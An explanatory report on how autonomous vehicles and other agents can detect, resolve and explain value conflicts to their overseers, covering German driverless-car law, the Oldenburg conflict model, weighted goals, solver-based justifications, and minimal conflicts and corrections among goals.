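# Explaining an Autonomous Agent's Value Conflicts to the People Who Oversee It

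## What a conflict-sensitive agent is and what its overseers must decide

A conflict-sensitive agent is an autonomous system that can recognise, reason about and act on conflicts among the goals and values it should uphold. Researchers developed the idea for self-driving vehicles, though the same problem arises for any software that acts for people under several instructions at once. In their introductory example, a dog runs in front of a self-driving car on a quiet suburban road, too close for the car to avoid it by braking alone. The car can swerve toward an oncoming car that might make room, steer right into the roadside barrier, or continue straight and hit the dog.

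The example comes from *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), an AIhub post by the researchers themselves. They write that the first two options risk only material damage, while the third harms a living creature. This is a little too simple, because the swerve does no harm if the other car moves over but causes a head-on crash with people inside if it doesn't. The ranking of the options therefore depends on something the car does not know. Two people who agree on how much dogs, bodywork and passengers matter can still disagree about the swerve if they disagree about what the other driver will do.

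An overseer is a person who can approve, change, stop or later correct what the agent does. Before the drive, an overseer must decide whether the car may wreck itself to spare an animal, and whether it may ever enter the oncoming lane to do so. That person needs to know which situations of this kind the car will meet and how it would act in them. During the event, a person can decide almost nothing, because a fraction of a second is too short to read a message. In a slower conflict, such as when a parked lorry blocks the road and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, a person has time to choose and needs to know the options, the drawbacks of each and how long the choice stays open. Afterwards, overseers need to know what else the car could have done, how its software interpreted the oncoming car's behaviour, whether that interpretation was correct, which goal the car gave up,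 and whether anyone had authorised giving it up.

Current crash reports answer few of these questions. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report that Waymo, the robotaxi company, filed with the US road safety regulator about a collision in Los Angeles in September 2026. An SUV crossed three lanes toward the robotaxi and struck it front to front. The report records the directions of travel, the lanes, the damage, and that the robotaxi had begun to slow. It does not mention alternatives, so a reader cannot tell whether the robotaxi had any.

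### From values to goals to rules

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the idea. It uses "value" broadly, to cover moral, legal, safety and social concerns. A motion planner, the part of the software that picks the car's next movements, cannot directly use a value such as kindness to animals, so developers have to translate it in two steps. They first express values as goals and rank them by priority. Then they turn the goals into rules and constraints: limits on what the car is able to do, boundaries on where it operates, and traffic law written as code. The planner searches only among the actions that these allow.

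For the dog, the value might become the goal "avoid hitting animals", ranked below "avoid injuring people" and above "avoid damaging the car". That ranking might then become a rule that the car leaves its lane for an animal only when the oncoming lane is empty. Each step loses information. An overseer who sees only the rule can check whether the car obeyed it, but she needs the goal to know why the rule exists and the value to judge whether the goal deserved its rank.

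German law contains a ranking of this kind. The government's bill on autonomous driving, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires an accident-avoidance system that weighs the importance of the legal interests at stake when some harm is unavoidable, and puts human life first. If the only choice is which human life to endanger, the system may not weigh personal characteristics. Parliament amended the bill before passing it but kept both rules. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) connects them with an ethics commission's earlier view that human life comes before animals and property.

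The two rules settle only part of the dog case. Under them, a swerve that endangers the people in the oncoming car is worse than hitting the dog. But they don't rank hitting the dog against hitting the barrier if the passengers are safe either way. Kriebitz and colleagues find further gaps. The Act does not define "personal characteristic", so it is unclear whether a car choosing between a jaywalker and a law-abiding pedestrian may take the jaywalking into account. They want public authorities, not manufacturers, to fill such gaps.

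A value conflict is a situation in which every available option compromises some value the agent should uphold. This includes the classic dilemmas, but Rakow and colleagues think those are rare in everyday traffic and focus more on routine trade-offs. For example, when one truck is overtaking another on the motorway, the slower truck could ease off to let it pass. No regulation requires this and it delays the slower truck's delivery, but it helps everyone behind them.

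Here the conflict lies inside one agent, between its delivery goal and its manners, whereas the model that Rakow and colleagues use describes conflicts between two agents. They therefore imagine a second agent, E, whose goals are the first agent's moral and social obligations. E cannot obstruct the first agent, so the first agent can always ignore it. They leave open how often a vehicle may ignore E before we should call it misaligned, but they offer an approximation, a pattern such as putting environmental concerns ahead of driving efficiency for more than half of the total distance. An engineer can monitor a quota like that, but it is a poor reason for any single decision. A passenger who asks why the car took the slow road this morning learns little from hearing that the car had used up its quota for fast roads.

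### Goals, beliefs and actions

The underlying model comes from *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), a University of Oldenburg paper that adapts Johan Galtung's conflict triangle from peace research. The paper traces the triangle to a 1969 paper and gives its three corners as incompatible goals, inconsistent beliefs and opposing actions. Galtung's own labels differ somewhat. His peace network, TRANSCEND, lists attitude, behaviour and contradiction, and counts both cognitions and emotions as attitudes. The Oldenburg model keeps the cognitions and drops the emotions, which is reasonable for a car but less obviously so for the cyclist next to it, whose fear may be the whole conflict.

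Galtung's view of where a conflict lies carries over intact. The summary of Galtung (2000), in *Conflict Transformation by Peaceful Means (The Transcend Method)*, describes conflict as incompatible goals, a problem to solve, rather than incompatible parties whom somebody must control. A drawing of the triangle in the AIhub post adds a horizontal line, with actions above it as the manifest part and goals and beliefs below it as the latent part. A bystander can film the swerve but not the goal or belief behind it, so an explanation has to supply them.

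"Belief" is a technical term here for whatever the system's software currently treats as true, based on its sensors, its maps and messages from other vehicles. It implies no inner life. Since beliefs can be wrong, the model must distinguish believed conflicts, which exist according to the agent's beliefs, from actual conflicts, which exist in the world. Either can occur without the other. Damm and colleagues give formal conditions in terms of what each party could achieve with the other's help.

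Suppose the car's software predicts that the oncoming car will hold its line, so it rules out the swerve and steers into the barrier. But the oncoming car had already begun to pull over. The conflict was believed but not actual, because a solution that suited both cars existed. Rakow and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which a car overtakes cyclists closely and makes them uncomfortable. The car's travel-time goal conflicts with its goal of sparing them discomfort, but the car cannot detect discomfort and so records no conflict. This second mismatch is more troublesome for oversight because the conflict will appear in none of the agent's explanations, and the cyclist has to report it. A mistaken belief will at least appear in an honest account of the decision, where someone can compare it with the facts.

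### Resolving a conflict and handing it over

Rakow and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent can respond to a conflict. The agent can resolve it by selecting or carrying out an action. It can delegate the resolution, which makes an outside authority responsible for the choice. Or it can transfer control, so that someone else operates the vehicle. "Handover" covers both delegation and transfer.

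German law for driverless cars lets a car delegate a decision to a person without handing over control. Under the bill before the Deutscher Bundestag, a car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule first puts itself into a minimal-risk state, in practice a safe stop. It then proposes manoeuvres to a person called the technical supervisor and supplies data on the situation. The supervisor decides whether to approve a manoeuvre, and the car carries out the approved one itself. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no remote driving" among the premises of the law.

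Someone must decide in advance which conflicts the agent resolves itself and which it hands over. Engineers already specify an operational design domain, the range of road types, weather and speeds in which an automated vehicle can operate safely. A value-aligned operational design domain (VODD) also specifies which goals the agent may sacrifice on its own in that setting, how those goals rank in importance, and when and to whom it must hand over a conflict. For example, a VODD might let the car trade punctuality against energy use on a leisure trip, but make it put punctuality first on the way to an important meeting.

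The 2025 paper, by researchers at the German Aerospace Center and at universities in Britain, Germany, Norway and Brazil, is a design proposal. It contains an architecture and a list of open problems, but no implementation or user study. The earlier Oldenburg work it builds on has a prototype, which Damm and colleagues tried on what they call a toy example, two cars hopping from position to position on a two-lane highway. The paper also builds on value sensitive design, an established method in which designers investigate the values of the people a system affects throughout its development. Rakow and colleagues fault that method for lacking a formal treatment of conflicts that arise as a system runs. In an intermediate step, *Brake or Drive* (2023), Rakow and Schwammberger proposed using moral values to rank traffic rules that clash. None of these works measured whether explanations built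 this way help anyone decide better, so evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

### The overseers and their decisions

In cars that still have a driver, the driver is the person closest to the decision. Under the German Road Traffic Act (reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1*), the driver of a highly automated car may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over. He can override or switch off the automation at any time. He must take the wheel without delay when the system asks him to, or when the conditions for using it obviously no longer hold. A passenger in a driverless car has much less power and mostly sets preferences, such as how much a late arrival matters.

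A driverless car's technical supervisor can release a manoeuvre that the car proposes, specify a different one in some cases, or deactivate the car. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport stresses that the supervisor does not replace the driver and need not watch constantly, so she comes to most conflicts knowing only what the car sends her. The bill took account of this by limiting her duty to release a manoeuvre to cases where the car's data made it possible to assess the situation. The car must also check any manoeuvre she specifies and stop safely instead if the manoeuvre would endanger people. The supervisor must be a natural person. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom asks lawmakers to let a company hold the role too, which would help fleets to grow but would make it harder to say whom an explanation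 is for.

Engineers and regulators decide at a greater distance and for many cars at once. Engineers set the goals, their ranking and the VODDs before deployment, and after a conflict they can redesign the car's perception, its available actions or its goals. In Germany the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle and, in most cases, a state authority approves the area where it may drive. Under the bill, a withdrawal of either approval takes effect even while the holder contests it. Cars can also be recalled. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a recall that followed several incidents in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

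Decisions at this distance depend on what the car recorded. The bill before the Deutscher Bundestag required the vehicle's keeper, usually a fleet operator, to store data whenever a "conflict scenario" such as an accident or near-accident occurred, and also after any unplanned swerve. The incident with the dog would meet both conditions. The bill lists thirteen items to store, including position, speed, acceleration, weather, software version and outside commands, but it omits the options open to the car and the goals it weighed.

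### Explaining a decision and explaining a neural network

An explanation of a decision gives the goals, beliefs and options that led to an action. For example, the car hit the barrier because its goals ranked an animal above its own bodywork and because its software predicted that the oncoming car would not move. Explaining a neural network's internals, by contrast, means finding out which features of the input, and which computations inside the network, produced a given output. Much of the unease about AI as a "black box", a phrase that Kriebitz and colleagues repeat, concerns these internals, but an overseer can often do without them. If a planner works from an explicit list of goals and a stored set of beliefs, its decision can be explained directly from those records.

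Both jobs can be necessary when someone questions a belief. In an example from Damm and colleagues, car A wants to change lane while car B approaches from behind. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, indicates that B is slow. The model labels each piece of evidence with its source and assigns contradictory pieces to different possible worlds. B then reports that it is fast, A's software gives this report more weight than its own sensors, and A plans to change lane after B has passed. This fully explains the decision, including which evidence A discarded, but not why the lidar reading was wrong. If a trained network calculated B's speed from the lidar data, an engineer who wants to prevent the next error has to look inside that network or test it systematically.

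The dependence is greater when one network maps camera images directly to steering, with no separate record of goals or beliefs. Any explanation in terms of goals is then reconstructed after the fact. It may be accurate, but the only way to find out is to test it against the network, by changing the inputs or examining the computation.

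## Modelling the conflict so that its causes can be read off

When a planner keeps an explicit record of its goals and beliefs, a program can use it to compute whether the agent faces a conflict and which goals and beliefs are responsible. The program needs a conflict model, which describes the parties' goals, beliefs and possible actions in a form that software can reason about. The Oldenburg model by Damm and colleagues describes two cars in this way. It starts with a definition of conflict for agents that have complete information about each other, then replaces the facts with beliefs.

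### Conflict with complete information

Two agents, A and B, are in conflict if three conditions hold:

- A could achieve all its goals if it also controlled B.
- B could achieve all its goals if it also controlled A.
- No joint strategy achieves the goals of both.

A strategy is a rule for choosing an agent's next action based on what has happened so far, and a joint strategy does this for both agents at once.

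*Explain It for Safety*, by Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues, applies the conditions to a variant of the dog example. An obstacle blocks car A's lane, a crash barrier lines the road, and car B is approaching in the opposite lane. A's goals are to avoid the obstacle and the barrier. B's goals are to keep its speed and to stay off the uneven, slippery edge of its lane. If A controlled B, it could move B to the edge and drive through the gap, and if B controlled A, it could steer A into the barrier. No way of steering the two cars achieves all four goals, so A and B are in conflict.

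The two conditions about control distinguish conflicts from bad luck. If A would hit the obstacle even with B's full help, then B is not part of the cause, and mentioning B in an explanation would be misleading.

Whether a joint strategy exists depends heavily on how engineers word the goals. Rakow and colleagues illustrate conflict with two vehicles that reach a narrowing in the road at the same time, each with the goals of proceeding and avoiding a collision. If "proceed" means getting through eventually, one car can wait for the other and both can achieve both goals, so there is no conflict under the definition. If it means getting through without stopping, there is one. When the cars have incomplete information, they conflict even under the lenient wording, because each might wait for the other and neither would get through.

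### Possible worlds, goals and weights

Real cars have to decide on partial and sometimes contradictory information, so Damm and colleagues give each agent a set of possible worlds. Each world is a model of how the situation may have developed, how it stands now, and how it could continue depending on what A, B and the rest of the traffic do. One further model represents the actual world, which A cannot access directly. A winning strategy must achieve A's goals in every world that A considers possible, but it can still fail if the actual world is not among them.

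The goals are formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), a longer preprint of the same work, gives several of these formulas. Comfort requires A's speed to be slow or medium at each of the next three steps. Collision-freedom requires A's position to differ from both B's and the obstacle's at each of the next ten steps.

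Taken literally, the formula for collision-freedom compares positions along the road and ignores lanes, so two cars side by side in separate lanes would count as having crashed. The preprint's own sample run puts A and B side by side. Damm and colleagues presumably mean lane and position together, and the slip is harmless on paper. In a vehicle, it would produce a conflict every time another car drew level. The explanation would correctly trace that conflict to the model's collision-freedom formula, even though no cars had collided.

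An agent cannot always achieve all its goals, so the model must specify which matter more. It assigns a whole-number weight to every combination of goals. In the comfort example, collision-freedom with comfort weighs 2, collision-freedom alone weighs 1, and every other combination weighs 0. Comfort therefore counts only when collision-freedom is also achieved, which a separate weight for each goal could not express. The drawback is that each added goal doubles the number of weights, so five goals need 32 and ten need 1,024.

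A set of goals is maximal if A can achieve all of it in every possible world and no other achievable set weighs more. Damm and colleagues use this notion to define a believed conflict. A's best plans are the joint strategies that would achieve a maximal set of A's goals if B helped. B might instead follow a plan that pursues B's own maximal goals, as A understands them. The definition therefore combines A's moves from each of A's best plans with B's moves from each plan B might follow. A believes that it may be in conflict with B if every one of A's best plans fails to achieve both sets of goals in at least one such combination.

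The definition assumes that B pursues its own goals without trying to harm A, while the rest of the world does whatever is worst for A. If B has no way of achieving its goals, the definition assumes that B may do anything. Suppose that A and B drive side by side and A's only goal is to avoid a collision. A has no believed conflict as long as B can avoid one as well. But if a broken-down car blocks B's lane and B cannot avoid a crash, B may do anything under the definition, so A believes that it is in conflict. This is cautious, perhaps too cautious, since a driver who cannot avoid a crash usually still brakes.

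### The algorithm

The algorithm turns the definition into a search with four steps.

1. Build the possible worlds. The program starts from A's observations, earlier beliefs and rules about the world. It sorts them into the largest groups that are free of contradiction, and each group describes a family of possible worlds.
2. Find A's strategies. The program collects the joint strategies that achieve a maximal set of A's goals in all those worlds, on the assumption that B helps.
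3. Test each strategy against B's goals. For each world, the program works out how B could achieve its own maximal goals there. It replaces the helpful moves in A's plan with the moves B would choose for itself, and checks whether both sets of goals still hold.
4. Extract the justifications when a test fails. The program discards the plan and stores the evidence, rules and goals that made it fail.

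If any plan remains, A can follow it. If none does, A believes that it is in conflict, and the program has already stored a cause for each plan it discarded. The program then tries to resolve the conflict by obtaining new information or changing the goals, and repeats the analysis after every change. When nothing more can change, it stops without a solution. Damm and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need an outside arbiter, so a handover would begin here.

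Two details of the search affect the quality of the explanations. The program stops testing a plan at the first failure, so it stores only one reason for discarding the plan, although there may be several. Damm and colleagues also allow a simple version of the extraction that returns every fact involved in the failing run, whether or not it contributed to the failure. An overseer who received that list would have to find the one contested speed reading among the positions and lanes of both cars at every step.

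### How a contradiction yields the reasons

A better extraction method uses a satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. If they cannot, many solvers can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the statements that is contradictory by itself. A core is minimal if removing any one statement ends the contradiction. Planning researchers use the same idea to find minimal conflicts among goals.

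The program turns a core into reasons by using the source labels on the statements, as in "radar: B is fast". A source can be a sensor, a rule or a goal, and the agent accepts or rejects all of a source's information together. A justification graph records which sources the program has combined. The individual sources are at the bottom, and each higher node contains all the information in the nodes below it. No node may contain a contradiction.

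In the earlier lane-change example, with B coming up from behind, an obstacle blocks A's lane. A's goal is to change lane behind B if B is fast, and ahead of B if B is slow. A's records contain the following statements:

- radar: B is fast
- lidar: B is slow
- rule: a car is not fast and slow at the same time
- observation: the road has two lanes

The minimal core is the radar reading, the lidar reading and the rule. It excludes the number of lanes because those three contradict each other however many lanes the road has. The rule is not in doubt, so the justification graph puts the two readings under separate nodes, each with the uncontested information. A therefore has one family of worlds in which B is fast and another in which B is slow.

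To find out why the plan of changing lane behind B fails, the program adds the statement that A achieves its goals and looks for the contradiction. In the worlds where B is slow, the core contains the plan, the goal of going ahead of a slow car, and the lidar reading. For the plan of going ahead of B, the core contains that plan, the goal of staying behind a fast car, and the radar reading. Together, the two cores show that A has no winning strategy because each sensor rules out one of the plans. Once A's software accepts B's report that it is fast, the worlds with a slow B are eliminated, so the objection to changing lane behind B no longer applies.

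The same disagreement between sensors can be irrelevant to a car with different goals. If A's goals are only to drive slowly and comfortably and avoid a collision, it can meet them all by staying in its lane and letting B pass, whatever B's speed. A log of sensor faults would list both cases alike, but an overseer can tell from the cores in which case the fault affected the decision.

Damm and colleagues' logic can express beliefs about beliefs, but the conflict analysis leaves them out, even though they are often what an explanation most needs. The analysis assumes that B believes in one of the worlds that A considers possible. This excludes a case mentioned in the preprint, in which A believes that there is an obstacle ahead and that B has not noticed it. For predicted conflicts, Rakow and colleagues propose an explanation that includes how the other party sees the situation, what it is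 trying to achieve and what it will probably do. The algorithm can supply the first of these only if A considers the other party's view possible. It could not supply the view of a driver who pulls out because a lorry hides the obstacle from her.

### Resolving the conflict in four levels

When A has no winning strategy, the algorithm tries four levels of resolution. Each requires more cooperation than the last and leaves the cars less privacy.

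Sharing observations is the least demanding option. It works when A has a good plan for each of its possible worlds and only needs to find out which one it is in. The explanation includes the evidence that conflicted and the evidence that resolved the conflict. In the lane change it might read: "The car waited because its radar and lidar disagreed about the speed of the car behind. The other car reported that it was moving fast, so this car let it pass before changing lanes."

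If observations are not enough, the cars share strategies. Suppose B is fast but far enough back to slow down a great deal. If B did slow down, A would rather go first. A asks whether B plans to slow down, and B answers that it does not. The explanation now depends on B's announcement: "The car changed lane behind B because B had announced that it would keep its speed." If B slows down after all, this explanation of A's decision is still true, and an investigator knows to look at B.

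If B does not say what it will do, the cars can share goals instead. A tells B that it would prefer B to stay fast, and B adopts this as a goal. The traffic moves just as it did when B only announced its plan, but the explanation is now "B kept its speed because A had asked it to." An overseer who has to apportion responsibility would want to know that B committed itself for A's benefit.

At the last level, the cars agree which goals to sacrifice, because they have exchanged what they can and still cannot achieve everything. This is the only level at which either car loses a goal. The explanation has to name the goals they gave up, the goals they kept, and the ranking that decided between them: "The car gave up its immediate lane change so that B could keep its speed, because traffic in the fast lane has priority."

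An engineer can therefore use the level that ended a conflict to decide where to look for improvements. Many conflicts ending with shared observations suggest that the sensors need work, while many ending in a sacrifice suggest that somebody should review the ranking or the situations the fleet sends its cars into.

All four levels assume a partner that answers, and the model assumes that messages arrive. A can learn about an old car with a human driver only by observing it. Wording a message so that another vehicle can act on it is a separate design problem. The algorithm updates beliefs and goals but never the list of actions, so it cannot discover that A could sound its horn if nobody put the horn in the model. As Schwammberger and colleagues point out, the model also leaves out the negotiation. Under the model, the cars should choose the achievable set of goals with the highest weight,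 but it doesn't specify how two cars with different weights would agree on one.

### The lane change in numbers

Damm and colleagues work through an example of a sacrifice but give no figures. The weights below are invented for illustration and are added together. Avoiding a collision counts 100 for each car, B driving fast counts 6, A changing lane now counts 3, and A driving fast counts 2. The obstacle is so close that A must slow down unless it changes lane at once.

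| What happens | Goals achieved | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down and waits, B passes | both cars' collision-freedom, B fast | 100 + 100 + 6 = 206 |
| A changes lane now, B slows down | both cars' collision-freedom, A changes lane now, A fast | 100 + 100 + 3 + 2 = 205 |
| A keeps its speed and hits the obstacle, B passes | B's collision-freedom, B fast, A fast | 100 + 6 + 2 = 108 |

All five goals together would weigh 211, but the cars cannot achieve them all. The best feasible set weighs 206, so A waits.

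The chosen option beats changing lane now by one point. If A's lane change had a weight of 5 instead of 3, changing now would total 207 and A would go first. A weight of 4 would produce a tie. Cutting the weight of B's speed from 6 to 4 would also reverse the choice, by 205 to 204. Raising the weight of collision-freedom from 100 to 1,000 would not change the choice, because both leading options include it for both cars.

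This affects what reason A can truthfully give. If a passenger asks why the car waited instead of changing lane, "for safety" is the wrong answer, since both options were safe. The car waited because B's speed counted 6 and A's two competing goals together counted 5. The passenger can't judge from those numbers whether the decision was good, but she can agree or disagree with Damm and colleagues' reason for preferring B, which is that B is in the fast lane. An engineer also needs the numbers to see how close the decision was.

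Adding up weights also creates a loophole. Suppose A's developers add the goal "arrive on time" with a weight of 2, and A can achieve it only by changing lane now. The total for A's preferred option rises to 207 and that option wins, although nothing on the road has changed. Because the model attaches weights to combinations, somebody who noticed the overlap between arriving on time and driving fast could correct for it.

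### A conflict between an agent and its own obligations

For conflicts inside one agent, Rakow and colleagues use E, the imagined second agent whose goals are A's obligations. They do not work out what the definition of conflict becomes in this case, but it is easy to derive if E has no actions.

Controlling E then gives A nothing that it did not already have, while E controlling A means that A acts only on its obligations. The three conditions become:

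- A can achieve its own goals if it ignores its obligations.
- A can meet its obligations if it ignores its own goals.
- A cannot do both.

This fits the slow truck from the earlier example. The truck can deliver on time by holding its speed or be considerate by easing off, but it cannot do both if the schedule has no slack. The definition is simpler than the one for two cars because A does not have to predict what E will do.

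However, most of the resolution procedure does not apply here, because E has no sensors, no plans and nothing to promise. A can still gather information about the world, and may find that the conflict was only believed, for instance because the warehouse is running late and the delivery can wait. Otherwise, A has to sacrifice a goal. Nobody negotiates on E's behalf, so the weights alone determine which goal A sacrifices, and an explanation of the decision should include who set them.

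A harder case arises when the obligations clash with each other. In a version of the dog example with only two options, A must either hit the dog or swerve in front of an oncoming car. E's goals are to spare the dog and to stay out of an occupied lane. A cannot achieve both, even if it has no other goals. The definition for complete information requires that A be able to meet its obligations, so this case does not count as a conflict between A and E, although most people would call it a dilemma.

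The belief-based definition works better because it requires only the maximal set of E's goals that A can achieve. If staying out of an occupied lane outweighs sparing an animal, that set contains only the lane goal. Suppose A's own goal is to keep its bodywork intact, and its software predicts that the oncoming car will make room. Only swerving would achieve A's goal, but it would violate the weightier obligation to stay out of the lane. The model now correctly shows a conflict between A and E.

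But if A's only goal of its own is to reach its destination, it can stay in its lane, hit the dog and drive on. This achieves A's goal and the maximal set of E's goals, so the model's output shows no conflict and omits the dog's death. If the two obligations had equal weight, there would be two maximal sets, each plan would fail to achieve one of them, and there would again be a conflict. Whether the model detects a dilemma therefore depends on whether the weights are equal.

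*Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) takes a similar approach with numbers, counting only the harm above the unavoidable minimum. If a car's four possible actions would kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, the counted harms are 0, 4, 0 and 2. This works well for choosing an action, since every option kills at least five people. But it would be grotesque to report zero harm to an overseer when five people had died. The remedy in both cases is to keep the full account alongside the reduced one. For the dog, the agent would record E's complete list of goals together with the part it achieved, and the difference would be the sacrificed obligation.

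### What the model leaves out

Damm and colleagues tested their prototype, a Java program that uses the Yices solver, only on variations of their toy example, so it is weak evidence that their approach works in practice. Neither version of the paper gives running times or compares the extracted causes with what a person would consider the cause.

Running time would be a problem, since the algorithm examines every strategy, and Damm and colleagues say they did not aim for efficiency. At each step in the preprint's highway model, a car can change lane or stay in its lane, and can accelerate, brake or keep its speed, which gives six combinations. Over the ten steps of the collision goal, one car has about 60 million possible sequences of actions, and two cars together have about 3.7 quadrillion. A solver can rule out many of these together, but a car in traffic would need a much smaller model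 or a faster method.

The model also handles only two agents at a time and treats all others as part of the hostile environment. Schwammberger and colleagues describe a car that is waiting at a traffic light between two other cars and blocking an emergency vehicle. Either neighbour could make room, but under the two-agent model the car can negotiate with only one and must treat the other as hostile. An explanation based on this analysis might attribute the blockage to the car in front, even though the car behind could have solved the problem just as easily.

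The algorithm examines a single moment and assumes that A's perception does not change while it runs, although a car at 130 km/h covers about 18 metres in half a second. A single moment also cannot show how often A has disregarded its obligations in the past, so the quotas that Rakow and colleagues suggest for E would need a separate record.

A later framework, Rakow's (2022) *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, addresses changing beliefs by linking each history of observations to the beliefs that the agent forms from it. In its running example, a car's goal is to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The turn is safe if the oncoming car is fast but not if it is slow. The software takes red cars to be fast and blue cars to be slow, but its sensor confuses the two colours at a distance. A slow blue car therefore looks fast at first, so turning seems safe. One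 step later the sensor gets the colour right, the software revises its belief, and the car drives straight on. The early mistake does no harm because the car did not have to decide yet. However, an explanation computed before the belief was revised would justify a turn that the car never made.

Rakow also replaces the weights with a ranked list of goals. A plan's score is how far down the list it gets before its first failure. With B's speed ranked above A's goals, A would wait no matter how many goals its developers added at the bottom, which closes the loophole. But goals below the first failure don't count, so a plan that achieves all of them scores no better than one that achieves none. The framework also treats the whole environment as an adversary, so it can't represent what B was trying to achieve.

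Both approaches treat a goal as either achieved or lost, but in real traffic B could slow down a little and A could change lane a little later. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) allows for such compromises. It uses signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic for continuous quantities such as speed and distance. Where driving rules conflict, its method relaxes the negotiable ones by degrees and compares the results by their consequences, such as risk and progress. It looks for options that cannot be improved on one consequence without getting worse on another. An explanation based on this method could include how much of a goal the car gave up and what it gained in return. But if several such options remain, somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept for each minute saved.

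### Conflicts of other kinds

*Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2025) takes a broader view, classifying the conflicts that any autonomous agent may face among the rules, orders, norms and goals that apply to it. Its main categories are unsatisfiability, where the requirements themselves clash; mutual exclusivity, where the situation prevents the agent from meeting all of them; and uncertainty. Comparing the subtypes of these categories with the two-car model shows which conflicts the model can and cannot describe.

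| Type of conflict | Cause | Does the two-car model handle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasibility (unsatisfiability) | Two requirements directly contradict each other | Between agents, yes. Within one agent, only through maximal sets |
| Incommensurability (unsatisfiability) | The values have no common measure | No. The weights put everything on one scale |
| Resource contention (mutual exclusivity) | There is too little time, space or another resource | Yes. The lane change is an example |
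| Causal preclusion (mutual exclusivity) | Meeting one requirement makes another impossible | Yes, because strategies cover several steps |
| Epistemic uncertainty | The agent lacks knowledge about the world | Yes, through possible worlds |
| Probabilistic uncertainty | Outcomes depend on chance | No. Possible worlds have no probabilities |

Without probabilities, the model's explanations can be ambiguous. A plan must succeed in every possible world, so failure in even a very unlikely one rules it out. "The car had no winning strategy" may therefore mean that every option was dangerous, or that one doubtful sensor reading left a remote possibility open, and an overseer would react very differently to each.

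Jones and colleagues think clashes in the wording of requirements are easier to deal with before deployment, because engineers can find many of them by analysing the rules. They focus on conflicts that arise from the situation, using a simulated drone ship as an example. In one scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the drone ship can reach only one in time. All four rescues fall under the same standing order, so ranking duties cannot help it choose. Instead, the drone ship compares the rescues by the ransom at stake and its chance of arriving in time. Over 1,000 runs, combining the two prevented more ransom payments than going to the nearest ship or the most valuable one.

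Damm and colleagues' model could represent the four rescues as four goals, but someone or something would have to calculate their weights on the spot. The duty to protect shipping applies equally to all four choices, so an explanation would also have to name the feature that distinguished the chosen ship from the others.

Another scenario concerns a sailor who has fallen overboard while the drone ship is under urgent orders to return to port. A policy that weighs the rescue against the remaining fuel performs well on average, but sometimes turns the ship around after spotting the sailor. Jones and colleagues regard this as a breach of a widely held norm that rescue becomes a duty once the victim is in sight. In their simulation, a policy that never abandons a sailor it has spotted performs almost as well. They did not survey anyone about these judgements, though few people would defend abandoning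 the sailor. The norm is easy to write in temporal logic as a goal that whenever the ship has spotted a sailor, it must eventually rescue him. The weights could then rank this goal above the order to return. Without that goal, the model would list fuel and the order to return as the reasons for leaving him, and would not show that a duty had been sacrificed.

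## Working out which goals were sacrificed and what keeping them would cost

In the lane-change example, car A sacrificed two goals, changing lane at once and driving fast, so that car B could keep its speed. The first goal is all-or-nothing, but A can miss its preferred speed by a little or a lot. These sacrifices need different explanations. For all-or-nothing goals, a program has to find out which ones the agent cannot achieve together. For goals the agent can partly meet, the program has to find out how much of one the agent would lose by gaining more of another.

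### Minimal conflicts and minimal corrections

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all-or-nothing goals with a parent planning an afternoon. She wants to go shopping (worth 1 point to her), cook dinner (2 points) and take the children to a sports match (3 points). Dinner and the match both take up the evening, so she has to choose between them.

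A minimal conflict is a set of goals that the agent cannot achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. The parent's only minimal conflict is between dinner and the match. She cannot achieve all three goals either, but that set is not minimal because dinner and the match would still conflict if she dropped the shopping.

A minimal correction is a set of goals that the agent can drop to make all the others achievable, with no goal dropped unnecessarily. The parent has two minimal corrections, which are to drop dinner or to drop the match. Dropping dinner leaves her with 4 points and dropping the match leaves her with 3, so she should sacrifice dinner. To keep dinner, she would have to give up the match. In the planning literature, minimal conflicts are called minimal unsolvable subsets (MUS) and minimal corrections are called minimal correction sets (MCS).

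Once a program has found all the minimal conflicts, it can work out the corrections without calling the planner again. Every correction must include at least one goal from each minimal conflict, because otherwise a complete conflict would remain. Dropping one goal from each is also enough, because any unachievable set of goals contains a minimal conflict. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one element from each of them, so the minimal corrections are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts.

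In a second example, goal *a* is a morning dentist's appointment, *b* is a day trip and *c* is an afternoon piano lesson. The trip clashes with each appointment, but the appointments don't clash with each other, so the minimal conflicts are {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*}. The minimal corrections are {*b*}, which drops the trip, and {*a*, *c*}, which drops both appointments. A minimal correction therefore doesn't always contain the fewest goals or lose the least value. If the trip is worth 5 points and each appointment 2, dropping both appointments loses 4 points instead of 5 and is the better choice, although it sacrifices more goals.

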